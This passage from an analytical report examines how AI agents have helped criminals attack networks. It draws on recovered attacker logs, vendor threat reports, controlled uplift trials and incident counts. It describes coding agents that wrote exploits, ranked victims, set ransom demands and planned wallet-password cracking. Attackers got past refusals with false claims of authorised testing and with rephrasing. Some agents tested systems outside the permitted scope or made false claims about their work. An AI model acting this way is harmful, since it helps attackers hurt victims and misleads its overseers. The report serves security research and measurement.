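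Spies have even more to read. GTG-20006 used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. GTG-10007 had thirteen agents collecting public military and government material on a schedule, and another process summarised and scored each item. The same arrangement would work on stolen mail. None of these cases includes a measure of how often the agent sorted material correctly. If an agent overlooks one important letter among 300,000, there is no sign of the mistake, so the spy may be satisfied with the results.

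### What price to ask

In GTG-2002, the clearest case of an agent setting ransoms, Claude studied the financial records it had stolen, worked out how much to demand from each victim and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and Anthropic says a few were higher. Claude also wrote what it called profit plans, which compared extorting the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing individuals whose details were in it.

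This delegated a real judgement to the agent, one that used to require some knowledge of financial accounts. There is much less evidence that the agent judged well. A demand is well chosen if the victim pays it and would not have paid a great deal more. The amount demanded doesn't show either, and Anthropic does not report that anybody paid. The sample ransom notes and plans in Anthropic's report are simulations, so outsiders cannot assess the agent's reasoning for themselves.

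In the later cases, people seem to have made this decision themselves. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal who attacked AI companies, had earlier tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of one victim's data. Anthropic does not say that an agent chose this price, and it found that, in general, people were still heavily involved in turning stolen data into money. One of the GTG-50014 attackers claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted, an idea that probably did not come from an agent.

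Criminals have good reasons to be slower to let an agent decide how much to demand from a victim than to let it choose a path through a network. An agent that tries the wrong server can try another a second later, but one that demands ten times what the victim can afford may end the negotiation and waste weeks of work. A criminal with only a few victims would want to check the figure, though one with hundreds might not have the time.

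### Why cheap attacks reach small organisations

How many victims a criminal can afford to attack depends on the expected profit from each attack, which is the chance of success multiplied by the payment, minus the cost. Suppose a small company would pay $20,000 and an attack on it has a 5% chance of success. The attempt brings in $1,000 on average before costs. If it costs $5,000 in skilled labour, the attacker loses $4,000 on average and would do better to leave the company alone. If an agent cuts the cost to $200, the attacker makes an average profit of $800.

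The smallest payment worth pursuing is the cost of an attack divided by its chance of success. At a 5% chance of success, that is $100,000 for an attack that costs $5,000, but only $4,000 for one that costs $200. Far more organisations can pay $4,000 than $100,000, so cheaper attacks add many possible victims, nearly all of them small.

Low costs also make the income steadier. A single attempt fails 95% of the time, which would discourage anyone who had to spend $5,000 on it. A hundred attempts at $200 each cost $20,000, and one victim's payment covers that. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least two victims pay is about 96%, so the attacker can be fairly confident of a profit without knowing in advance which victims will pay.

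The $200 is invented, but it is close to the $168 median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, where there were no defenders. The figures from Wiz Research and Irregular are lower, but they leave out the cost of building the agent, adapting it to a target and paying the person who supervises it. Some criminals do not pay for the model. The GTG-50014 attackers stole AI access keys from their victims and switched to using them for their own work. They used one stolen key to attack other organisations for about three weeks, at its owner's expense.

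Being poor and uninteresting has long given small organisations some protection from attackers. UT Austin RSOC argues that institutions such as community colleges are losing this protection. It says an attacker no longer has to consider whether a college is worth an afternoon's work, because "the afternoon costs nothing". A small organisation may also be valuable because it gives attackers access to its customers' data, as software suppliers did for the GTG-50014 criminals.

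We have little direct evidence yet that attackers have moved towards smaller victims. The Zhuhai operator's agent did attack Chinese systems indiscriminately, but the attacks failed. Published cases are a poor guide because a dentist who quietly pays $4,000 is unlikely to be among them. The arithmetic is a good reason to expect such victims, but we can't tell from it how many there are.

It also leaves out costs that agents may not reduce. Somebody usually has to negotiate with the victim, prove that the data is genuine and launder the payment. Suppose this takes $3,000 worth of labour for each victim who pays. The company that would pay $20,000 is still worth attacking, because 5% of the remaining $17,000 is $850. For a victim who would pay $4,000, the same calculation gives only $50, which is too little to justify the attack. The smallest payment worth pursuing rises from $4,000 to $7,000.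 This makes the smallest organisations safer while people still have to collect the payments, but an agent that could set the price and handle the negotiation would remove much of that protection. Large numbers of attacks also leave more traces for the police, a risk that is hard to estimate.

Cheap attacks also change when attackers triage their targets. Suppose an attacker can pay $300 to research whether a company could afford a ransom. If an attack costs $5,000, the research is worth buying because it may keep the attacker from wasting that money on a company that can't pay. If an attack costs only $200, the research costs more than the attack it might prevent, so the attacker does better to attack everybody and find out afterwards who has money. Agents also make research cheaper, so attackers will still do some selection in advance. But the scarce skill becomes sorting the material from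 hundreds of break-ins, which is more than one person can read without an agent's help.

This gives small organisations a reason to take ordinary precautions even if they couldn't stop a determined intruder. Unit 42 found that the Zhuhai operator's agent failed because of routine settings, such as a form that required a login, and then moved on. If such precautions cut the chance of success in the invented example from 5% to 0.5%, the attempt is worth $100 on average, and even an attack that costs $200 loses money.

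## What low-skilled attackers gained, according to recovered logs

A coding agent usually saves session logs on the machine where it runs. The logs include what the user typed, the commands the agent ran, their output and often some of the model's reasoning. If an attacker leaves that machine exposed, or runs the agent on somebody else's machine, outsiders can read the logs without the AI company's help. Researchers recovered several sets of logs this way in 2026. Some came from people with little apparent skill, so they provide direct evidence of how much an agent can do for a novice.

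### One man and fourteen companies

The most detailed case is in OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026. An attacker had broken into a server and was using it to attack other organisations. The server's owner, a friend of the researchers, copied the attacker's working files before cleaning the machine. The files included complete installations of Claude Code and Codex, logs of more than 1,000 sessions, and tools and notes from break-ins at at least 14 companies.

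The attacker had also stolen the Claude Code installation, from a software developer who used it to build websites. He got into the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied everything on it to his own machine two weeks later. He also kept archives of other stolen installations, so he probably did this regularly, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*.

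Claude did nearly all of the hacking, while Codex mostly did research. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* and HEAL Security's *Hackers Using Claude and OpenAI’s Codex for Exploitation, and Data Exfiltration Activities* summarise who did what in more detail:

| Stage | What the attacker supplied | What the agents supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a way in | Address ranges, domains and search terms | Checked which services were exposed and which looked vulnerable |
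| Breaking in | A short instruction, sometimes a login | Researched known flaws, wrote exploits, ran them and confirmed access |
| Searching the network | A general request to go further | Found passwords, access keys and databases, and copied whole databases out |
| Valuing the haul | The question of what it was worth | Wrote a report on each victim and ranked the victims by estimated value |
| Making money | Questions about how criminals sell access | Researched the market and listed ways to profit, after some refusals |

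The attacker decided roughly where to look, and Claude identified which systems there were worth attacking. Once inside, Claude also found the invoices, financial records and administrators' accounts. The attacker thought to ask which victims were worth most, but Claude supplied the dollar figures. In this case, an agent made the tools, operated them and made many of the judgments, and people outside the AI companies could read how it did so. The logs don't show that anyone paid, so those readers could not tell whether the dollar figures were realistic.

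The researchers concluded that Claude supplied "much of the structure and technical execution that the attacker appeared to lack". They were right to say "appeared", because the logs show how little he contributed but are weaker evidence of how much he could have contributed if he had needed to. His instructions were short and vague, but he could manage several servers, knew how to search for exposed machines, and saw that a stolen agent was worth keeping.

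The exploits were only for n-days, so Claude probably saved him more labour by doing the affiliate's work inside each network.

The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, both at least a generation behind the leading models by the time of the report. In ExploitGym, the slightly newer Opus 4.6 could not exploit any flaw with the standard protections on. A model can therefore do badly on a hard test of exploit writing and still help a novice break into 14 companies, because those companies had left known flaws unpatched or used weak passwords. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that a free model running on the attacker's own computer could now do the same job, and OALABS thinks so too. That seems likely for work of this kind, though neither reports having tried it.

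### What he failed to get

According to Help Net Security, nothing in the logs confirms that the attacker made any money. His best chance came when he broke into a machine that processed payments on the Lightning Network, a system built on Bitcoin. He copied its encrypted wallet file, which controlled nearly 70 bitcoin, but he didn't have the password. He asked Claude to plan how to guess it, and Claude designed a system to split the guessing among 14 machines he had already broken into, some of which belonged to governments.

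Whether such a system succeeds depends on the password. If the password is long and random, both well-designed and crude systems fail.

He had trouble with the business side too. The two agents blocked only ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, because they usually accepted his false claim that he was doing authorised testing. Most of those ten were questions about how to make money from stolen data. He rephrased them and eventually got a list that included extortion, selling access, email fraud and outright theft. He also had Codex research brokers who trade in stolen access, which suggests that he didn't know any and still had to find a buyer who trusted him.

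The lack of income in the logs is only moderate evidence that he had none. If he sold something through a forum or a private chat, the agents would have had no record of it.

Claude's help with the technical work did not make him more careful, and his own mistakes then exposed him. He had Claude edit his résumé, which contained his full name and education, in the same installation he used for attacks. Later, while looking into a possible break-in on one of his own machines, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent. These details ended up on a server whose owner could read them.

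### A botnet run in plain Russian

The Gemini CLI user whose logs Trend Micro studied ran a small botnet, a set of hijacked computers that one person controls through a server. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) reports that he controlled eight computers in a dental clinic and could reach its patient database. It dates the logs to between 19 March and 21 April 2026.

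In March, firewalls and antivirus software began to block the connections between the clinic's computers and his server. He had Gemini write a short guide to the old set-up and then told it to move everything to a new server. The new server was running six minutes later, after Gemini had fixed two errors without his help. The botnet still wasn't working, though the headlines focused on those six minutes. When he returned from a break an hour and a half later, Gemini reported that none of the hijacked computers had connected. It eventually found that the old server was still receiving some of the traffic and told him to shut it down. He regained control of all the clinic's computers 2 hours and 40 minutes after he had started.

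That is still fast for someone who did none of the debugging. He also ran the botnet day to day by asking Gemini questions in Russian, such as which machines were on and which of their files looked interesting. Asking which files looked interesting left some of the target triage to the agent. During the move alone, Gemini made 59 suggestions he had not asked for.

The estimate that he did 11% of the work is based on his share of the text in the logs, so, like the 80 to 90% figure for GTG-1002, it is a poor measure of who made the important decisions. Trend Micro also puts the AI's output at twelve times his, although a split of 89 to 11 makes it about eight times. Its estimate that the AI did 80% of the design is a judgement, because design can't be counted in units. The claim that Gemini wrote all the code and ran all the commands is much firmer, because the logs record each command.

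Trend Micro argues that three text files, about four pages in all, can now replace the person with years of experience whom a criminal would once have had to hire for an operation like this. But it also found that the botnet's code was simple and had nothing to hide it from security software, and it thought an experienced developer could have written it in a day. The files therefore save a criminal perhaps a day of a specialist's time. They do so again whenever defenders take a server down, and another criminal could copy them and benefit in the same way.

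The money we know he made came from fraud, a different part of his business. Lyons (2026), in *A Russian speaker and jailbroken Gemini went on a hacking spree*, reports that he posed as an American veteran on the messaging app Telegram, reached about 17,000 subscribers and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallets. Trend Micro called him "low-skilled", but it also found that he had kept an online community going for five years. He was new to running servers but had long experience with fraud.

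His logs also contain failures. Gemini's password guesses got him into only a few websites. When he asked for self-spreading malware, Gemini refused and he moved on to something else. He also gave it a victim's stolen collection of passwords. Gemini worked out which company the victim could log in to, found a route through the company's remote-access system and located an internal control panel. But the attempt failed when the session grew too long and the model lost track of the task. GTG-10007's agents avoided this problem by keeping records between sessions. Gemini's user had done much the same for his server move, but apparently not here.

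### Where novices got stuck

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, from August 2026, covers more people, using session histories and related files that users of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini had exposed by mistake. The researchers concluded that how much AI helps attackers depends largely on their existing skill. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reported that novices struggled to get beyond the tools themselves.

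One of these novices wanted to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. A model wrote the software, which the novice barely understood and could not maintain without the model's help. By the time the televisions failed to connect properly, the model had begun to treat the software as suspicious, and it resisted requests to repair it.

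Others hoped to earn bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws. They asked the model for serious flaws of every kind without suggesting where to look, and complained when the results disappointed them. Some also had the model write the reports. Talos expects such reports to have little value and doubts that the people submitting them could answer questions about them.

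More experience did not guarantee success either. A Brazilian operator with some security training had an agent try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked. Some of that operator's work may have been legitimate testing. A Chinese-speaking operator's agent took more than 4,200 actions over two long sessions. It found surveillance camera recordings that anyone could reach without an account. When the operator asked it to take over a server, it tried an exploit repeatedly and finally recorded that it had failed.

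A French speaker whom Talos rated as a novice-to-intermediate programmer did better, using AI to turn public research on a known flaw into a system for collecting passwords and access keys. The attacker had a list of 9,180 machines to attack, and the files Talos recovered contained material from 54 targets, or about 0.6% of the list. Parts of the code were mislabelled or didn't work as intended, but an attacker can tolerate bad code and a success rate below 1% when each attempt takes little effort.

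Another Talos case suggests why knowledge still matters. Someone who knew the bulk-email business well, but not programming, had AI build a system for sending mail to tens of millions of addresses. In much of the log, the AI is fixing faults that its own earlier changes had caused. The operator noticed implausible figures that a newcomer to the business might have accepted, such as a report that all 2,050 messages had arrived.

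The most skilled users in the study gained far more. They built Hephaestus, a framework that divided an intrusion among more than a dozen specialised agents and could run from reconnaissance to lasting access without human help. Talos found that it had broken into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia.

Talos' conclusion about skill is partly circular. The researchers had to judge people's skill from the same files that showed how well their projects went, so someone whose project went badly was more likely to look like a novice. But they also used other clues, such as whether a person asked how to run a finished program, and the gap between the television owner and the Hephaestus team is too wide to be explained by how the researchers classified them.

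These novices still did much worse than the man in the OALABS case, perhaps partly because he had chosen an easier job. He could use known flaws against any company that had not fixed them and move on when an attack failed, whereas the owner of the televisions needed one particular program to keep working. The way the logs were found also affects the comparison. OALABS got the man's files because he had left them on a server he had broken into, so a novice who never broke into anything would not have been found this way. Talos gathered files from exposed machines, which turned up failures as well.

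### How far to trust the logs

Recovered logs are the best evidence from real attacks of how attackers and AI agents divide the work. They show who proposed an idea, who wrote the code and how many attempts failed first, including embarrassing failures that a company might leave out of a report on its notable cases. Outsiders can sometimes check the logs too. The Israeli company Gambit studied 28 chats between a ransomware group called Aur0ra and an AI agent made by Cursor, and withheld the victims' names. The chats were still online, and Satter, writing for Reuters, reports that the news agency read some of them and identified six victims.

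All of these logs come from people who made mistakes. Careful attackers delete their records or keep them on machines that nobody else can reach, and they are probably more skilled in other ways too. The logs are therefore a poor guide to what skilled attackers do with agents. We also can't use them to estimate how many novices attempt attacks, or what proportion make any progress.

Some of the recovered records don't show clearly what the AI contributed. For the French speaker, Talos recovered instruction files, tools and results, but no conversation, so it had to infer how the person and the AI had divided the work. Another operator, a Turkish speaker, had up to 582 hijacked machines mining cryptocurrency at once and received payments for it, which is some of the best evidence of income in the study. But the recovered conversations are about other work on the operator's servers, and don't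 show that AI helped to build or run the mining operation.

An agent's account of an attack can also be wrong, as Claude's sometimes was in the GTG-1002 campaign, so a log can contain false claims. OALABS had command output and other files from the break-ins as well as Claude's reports, so it did not have to rely on the reports alone.

Even a complete log cannot show uplift, the difference AI made to what an attacker achieved. Without AI, the man who got into 14 companies might have got into none, or he might have downloaded public exploits and got into five. OALABS' evidence makes a large uplift plausible, particularly in the work inside each network, but measuring it would require controlled trials in which similar people attempt the same tasks with and without AI.

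## How uplift is measured and what the measurements show

Uplift is the success rate with an AI agent minus the success rate without it, for the same people attempting the same task in the same amount of time. Nobody can measure this exactly, because someone who has already broken into a network knows the way in when they try again. Researchers therefore divide similar people into two groups at random and give the agent to only one group. The success rate of the other group, called the control group, is roughly what the first group's would have been without the agent.

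Suppose 40 novices attack a test network with ordinary tools and 6 get in, while 18 of another 40 get in with an agent. The success rates are 15% and 45%, a gain of 30 percentage points. The same agent can produce very different figures for other people or against another baseline, as these invented results show:

| Who takes part, and what the control group has | Succeed in the control group | Succeed with the agent | Gain |
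|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, ordinary tools | 6 of 40 (15%) | 18 of 40 (45%) | 30 points |
| Experts, ordinary tools | 32 of 40 (80%) | 36 of 40 (90%) | 10 points |
| Novices, ordinary tools and last year's chatbot | 14 of 40 (35%) | 18 of 40 (45%) | 10 points |

The experts gain less because most of them would have succeeded anyway, although the agent still halves their failures. In the last row, the agent is as good as in the first, but the older chatbot had already supplied 20 of the 30 points. A government that wants to know how much AI has changed crime needs the first row's baseline, while a company deciding whether to release a new model needs the last row's, because attackers will keep the old model either way. But a company that compares each release only with the previous one could see a series of small gains and miss a large total increase. A researcher described this as a "boiling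 frog" problem to Paskov, Wei and colleagues (*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, 2026).

Measured uplift also depends on the difficulty of the task. If everyone succeeds or everyone fails, with or without the agent, the measured uplift is zero, even if the agent got people through most of the task.

Chance also affects the measured gains. With 40 people in each group, a measured gain of 30 points is compatible with a true gain of anywhere from about 11 to 49 points, and the experts' 10-point gain could easily be luck. A trial would need about 200 experts in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 10-point gain.

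Organisations also disagree about what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes standards for these trials, found that RAND counts any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while Britain's AISI asks how bad actors might use AI to do harm. OpenAI has used the word for the difference between one version of a model and the next, a comparison that involves no people. The word also suggests improvement, though a trial may show that people performed worse with AI.

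### Trials with human participants

Few controlled trials of hacking with AI have been published. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports one that AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted practice attacks that involved networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Half could use leading 2025 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI.

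The main result was that AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether participants completed any of the three full attacks. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background.

The trial is weak evidence that chatbots were harmless. Dividing 157 people by skill and by access to AI leaves only a few dozen in each group, too few to distinguish an 18-point gain from chance. The harder attacks were so difficult that completion rates could hardly have revealed any uplift. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, because there would have been more than a handful of successes if the models had turned novices into competent intruders.

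Aguirre and colleagues also found that novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each attack. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people basic skills, motivation or both, and they carried on from there. This could matter more outside a laboratory than the completion rates suggest, because everyone in the trial had agreed to attempt an attack. The trial therefore could not measure how many people would attempt one only with AI.

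Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not statistically significant either. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish slowly, the true gain in speed for any one person could be larger than measured.

Within a month, RAND published a sequel, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). In April 2026, the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The researchers included almost no knowledge of hacking in their instructions and intervened only when a process hung. People with a chatbot and eight hours had almost never solved the harder challenges.

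The sequel was not a trial, because no novices were asked to use the agent, but the original participants provide a rough baseline. If novices could get the same results from Claude Code as the researchers did, uplift on the harder attacks would rise from about zero to nearly 100 points. That is an upper limit, because someone has to notice when a process has hung, and several of the novices in Cisco Talos' recovered logs got stuck on problems of that kind. In at least one case, an agent also built on progress that a different model had already made, which saved time and money.

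Even so, the original trial's conclusions about the harder challenges were out of date almost as soon as they appeared. Sperisen and colleagues think every good model will soon pass tests like these, which contain no active defenders. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models beat even AISI's much harder Zero Energy network at the first attempt in December.

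### A trial with a coding agent

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled trial in which people used a coding agent, which neither RAND study had done. They recruited 40 penetration testers, most with substantial experience, and paired people with similar backgrounds. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while the other could use no language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a simulated company network, starting from one address and a statement of which systems they were allowed to test.

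Experts graded every security weakness a tester demonstrated, from one point for minor information to eight for complete control of a system. Testers with the agent averaged 65.95 points, and those without it averaged 26.75. The tester with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs.

All 40 participants got into the outer part of the network. Thirteen of the 20 with the agent (65%) then found a weakness on an internal machine, compared with three of the 20 without it (15%), an uplift of 50 percentage points. The model cost about $7 per person.

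The agent in Yu and colleagues' study helped experienced people far more than chatbots had helped RAND's technical participants. Their study used a newer model, a tool that could run commands itself, and an open-ended task that left even good testers plenty of room to improve. Each of these differences probably contributed, but no trial has varied them one at a time.

The researchers also ran the agent once with nobody directing it. It scored 76, more than the average for either group of people, but never reached an internal machine because it had found many weaknesses in one application and kept working on it. When progress stalled on the same application, one tester told the agent to switch to another, and it got into the internal network from there. A second tester, told by the agent that it had run out of options, asked it to search more widely, and it succeeded. A third tester accepted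 a similar report from the agent and stopped.

A single unaided run can't show how often an agent would fail on its own. But these examples fit Wiz Research and Irregular's finding that agents were better at attacking a given target than at deciding where to look. Much of what people contributed in this trial was that kind of judgement. Nearly half of their 1,131 interventions involved telling the agent what to do next.

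The gains were uneven. The highest score, 158, came from someone working without the agent, and the unaided group found 16 weaknesses that nobody with the agent found. Reviewers rejected about a quarter of the findings reported by the agent's users and about a fifth of those reported by the unaided group. Fifteen of the agent's users tested systems outside the permitted area, compared with two unaided testers. A criminal would not care about permission, but might care if an agent tested unintended systems and set off alarms.

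Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it rarely refused requests during authorised testing, so the trial measures what an agent adds when safeguards rarely interfere. An automatic firewall protected the network's web applications, and they describe no human defenders. They tested one model on one network and warn against generalising from either.

### What novices and experts gain

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. Attackers use it to find the flaw that a patch fixes, and defenders use it to study malware. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, tested 24 novices and 24 experts on two programs of similar difficulty. Each person analysed one randomly chosen program with AI and the other without it. This comes close to comparing each person with themselves, although the two programs differ.

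The researchers graded each person's written explanation and divided the score by the time taken. With AI, novices' results roughly doubled, from about 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, and were no longer distinguishable from the experts'. The experts barely improved, and the models' errors about where the flaws were sometimes harmed their work. The study used older models such as GPT-4o. Participants could read the program but not run it, so a modern agent that can test its own guesses might help experts more.

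Results from a hacking contest suggest the opposite. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day event in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a lot, while less skilled teams had weaker outcomes. The organiser, Hack The Box, reports that the AI teams' advantage was greatest on medium-difficulty problems, at 3.89 times, and fell to 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. The best human team solved all 36 problems, and the best AI team solved 32.

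A peak at medium difficulty makes sense if easy problems leave little room for improvement and nearly everyone fails the hard ones. But the teams were not randomly assigned to groups, so those that brought an agent may have been more motivated, richer or better at programming, and any of these differences could have raised their scores. Hack The Box also uses the results to recommend that companies buy AI tools for their mid-career staff.

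A large contest is therefore weaker evidence of uplift than a small trial with a proper control group. *Decompiling the Synergy* and the RAND trial both found that novices gained more than people with training. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes that new claims about cause and effect should rest on results that would have less than a 0.5% probability of arising by chance if there were no real effect. Yu and colleagues' result for scores meets that standard, but the novices' gain in reverse engineering (a 3% probability) and RAND's main results do not.

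Defenders gain from AI too, though fewer trials measure how much. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri (2025) had 58 people look for phishing emails or signs of an intrusion. With AI, those checking emails raised fewer false alarms, and those looking for intrusions missed fewer of them. A trial that gives AI only to attackers doesn't measure these gains for defenders.

### Why trials are so rare

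In the summer of 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. Biology was the most common field, and the median study had 110 participants. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies because of security concerns or commercial secrecy.

Real attackers don't volunteer for studies, so researchers recruit students or professionals, who have different motives and usually less patience. Researchers also struggle to keep the control group from using AI, since anyone with a phone can consult a chatbot. Some lend participants locked-down laptops. Others offer an amnesty afterwards to participants who admit they cheated, and exclude their results.

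The AI may change during a trial. One of the researchers, who was planning a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model had begun refusing many more requests, though its name hadn't changed. Participants who joined before and after such a change would be testing different products. Companies could prevent this by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version, but that version would be out of date by the time the results appeared. Researchers would need new participants to repeat the trial on a newer version, since the old ones know the answers. RAND could retest its challenges in weeks only because its tests had no human participants.

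People's skill with AI also varies and improves over time. A researcher at an AI company thought complete beginners would gain little at first but might succeed after six months of practice. A trial of such beginners would therefore underestimate what patient criminals can do. Training participants beforehand would help, though it might make them more skilled than the typical novice attacker.

Some studies have no control group. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) gave an AI assistant to all 41 participants and ran autonomous agents on the same problems. This is a good way to learn how people work with AI, but it can't show what they would have done without it.

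### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

AI companies can observe actual attackers, which trials cannot do. A June 2026 analysis by Guru and colleagues covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised what each account had done, matched it to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, and gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100.

The score adds up the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and the observed or possible impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their parts, so one zero makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that a person who had built working malware would stand out even if nobody had found a victim yet.

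Guru and colleagues found that 574 of the users, or 69%, sought help developing capabilities, and 560 of these worked on malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used AI for lateral movement. The share of users whom the analysts rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out increasingly sophisticated operations more easily.

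The more useful finding, about malware, suggests that Anthropic's malicious users more often wanted help making tools than operating inside a victim's network, even though 80% of them used Claude Code, which can do both. But 6.5% is probably too low an estimate of the share of attackers who use AI for lateral movement, because Anthropic bans some people while they are still writing their malware, before they have a network to move through. Others may take the finished tool elsewhere or switch to another company's model for the later stages.

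The rise in risk is harder to interpret. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to match to ATT&CK, so the sample does not represent all attackers or all of Anthropic's malicious users. A person who spent a week inside a victim's network leaves more to analyse than one who asked for a single script. If investigators became better at finding or documenting long intrusions, the average score would rise even if attackers' behaviour had not changed. The analysts accept that better detection may explain part of the increase.

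Users' requests changed much less than their scores. The median user used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Requests shifted somewhat towards work inside networks. Searches for user accounts rose by 8.9% and automated copying of data by 6.2%, while requests to develop capabilities fell by 12%. These shifts match the direction that Guru and colleagues describe, but they seem small compared with the jump from 33% to 56%. One possible reason is the use of risk categories. If many users were just below the boundary for medium risk, a small rise in their scores would move a large share of them over it.

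Some of the inputs to the score also came from Anthropic's automated safety classifiers, so the company's software helped to grade how much harm its own model had contributed to. An error in a classifier could affect thousands of observations in the same direction, and a change to a classifier halfway through the year could be mistaken for a change in the attackers.

Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as the strongest marker of a high-risk user, since the 54 people who did it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for everyone. But they also say that lateral movement is among the most heavily weighted activities in their scoring, so people who do it will tend to have higher scores.

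Even a perfectly accurate score would not measure uplift, because it doesn't estimate what the same person would have done without Claude. The state-sponsored group GTG-1002 scored 100, the maximum. It may well have gained a lot from AI, but it would also have scored highly on threat profile and impact if its staff had typed every command themselves. Guru and colleagues state that their scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

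Their finding about skill calls for caution for the same reason. They report that technical sophistication was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and conclude that skill is a poor guide to how much uplift an attacker gets. But the rest of the score mixes the model's help with the damage done, so it can't distinguish an expert who needed little help from a novice who needed a lot. The RAND and reverse-engineering results suggest that skill does affect uplift.

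### A ledger of 289 incidents

Another way to track the problem is to count reported attacks. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger, lists 289 operations between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which somebody states or credibly suspects that the attackers used AI. The number rose from 5 in 2023 to 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026.

| Year | Reported incidents | AI carried out attack work itself |
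|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

The ledger's editors warn that their counts "show what got noticed and written up". The rise could come from more attackers using AI, more companies publishing reports about it, or more investigators looking for signs of it. The total also includes many entries unrelated to agents, such as early ones about a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and a video-call fraud with a swapped face.

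The growing share of cases in which AI did attack work is more informative than the total, because an increase in reporting of every kind would raise the total but leave the share unchanged. Almost no such attacks were recorded before 2025, when coding agents became widely available, so at least part of the change is surely real. Part of it may also reflect what security companies choose to publish. They are more likely to publish the discovery of an autonomous agent than that of a phishing email with improved grammar, because the agent makes a better story.

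The ledger grades the evidence for its 289 cases, classing 146 as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. "Strong" means that a credible investigator inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code. "Confirmed" means that somebody in a position to know, such as the AI company or the victim, has stated that AI was used and given evidence, though nobody else may have checked it. Two or more independent publishers reported 57 of the cases, and just one reported 201.

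Counts of this kind can show that a type of misuse happens, the minimum number of times it has happened, and which new methods investigators are finding. They can't show uplift, because they leave out attacks made without AI, which are needed for comparison. They also count a failed attempt the same as a break-in that affects thousands of people.

### What a sound evaluation would need

A trial that could settle the argument about uplift would need two control groups, one with only ordinary tools and one with a model that anyone can already download. The difference between them would show how much uplift downloadable models already provide. Two more groups would use the new agent, one with its safeguards on and one with them off.

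Trials need to be run both with safeguards off, to measure what the model could add if an attacker found a way round them, and with safeguards on, to measure what a customer can get, provided that participants have time to rephrase their requests. In the RAND trial, half of the people with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts. A test that stopped at the first refusal, as ExploitGym's attempts with the filters on largely did, would make safeguards look stronger than they are against a patient person.

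Each of the four groups should be split by skill level, such as novices, programmers without security training and experienced testers, which makes 12 groups. With 40 people in each, or 480 in all, the trial could detect a gain of 30 points, as in the invented example. Detecting a gain of 10 points would take about 200 people per group, or 2,400 in all. At the roughly $150 that Yu and colleagues paid each participant, fees would total $360,000. An AI company could easily afford this, but would find it much harder to recruit 800 experienced testers willing to give up a day.

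The network should also have people defending it, as Sperisen and colleagues recommend, and some of them should have AI. Suppose attackers succeed 20% of the time when neither side has AI, 50% when only the attackers do, and 30% when both do. A trial that gave AI only to attackers would measure an uplift of 30 points, but a company whose defenders had equally good AI would face an increase of only 10. The result would depend heavily on the defenders' skill, so the trial would need many teams of them. A cheaper version could record every alarm an attack set off and ask experienced defenders when they would have stepped in, without telling them which attackers had AI.

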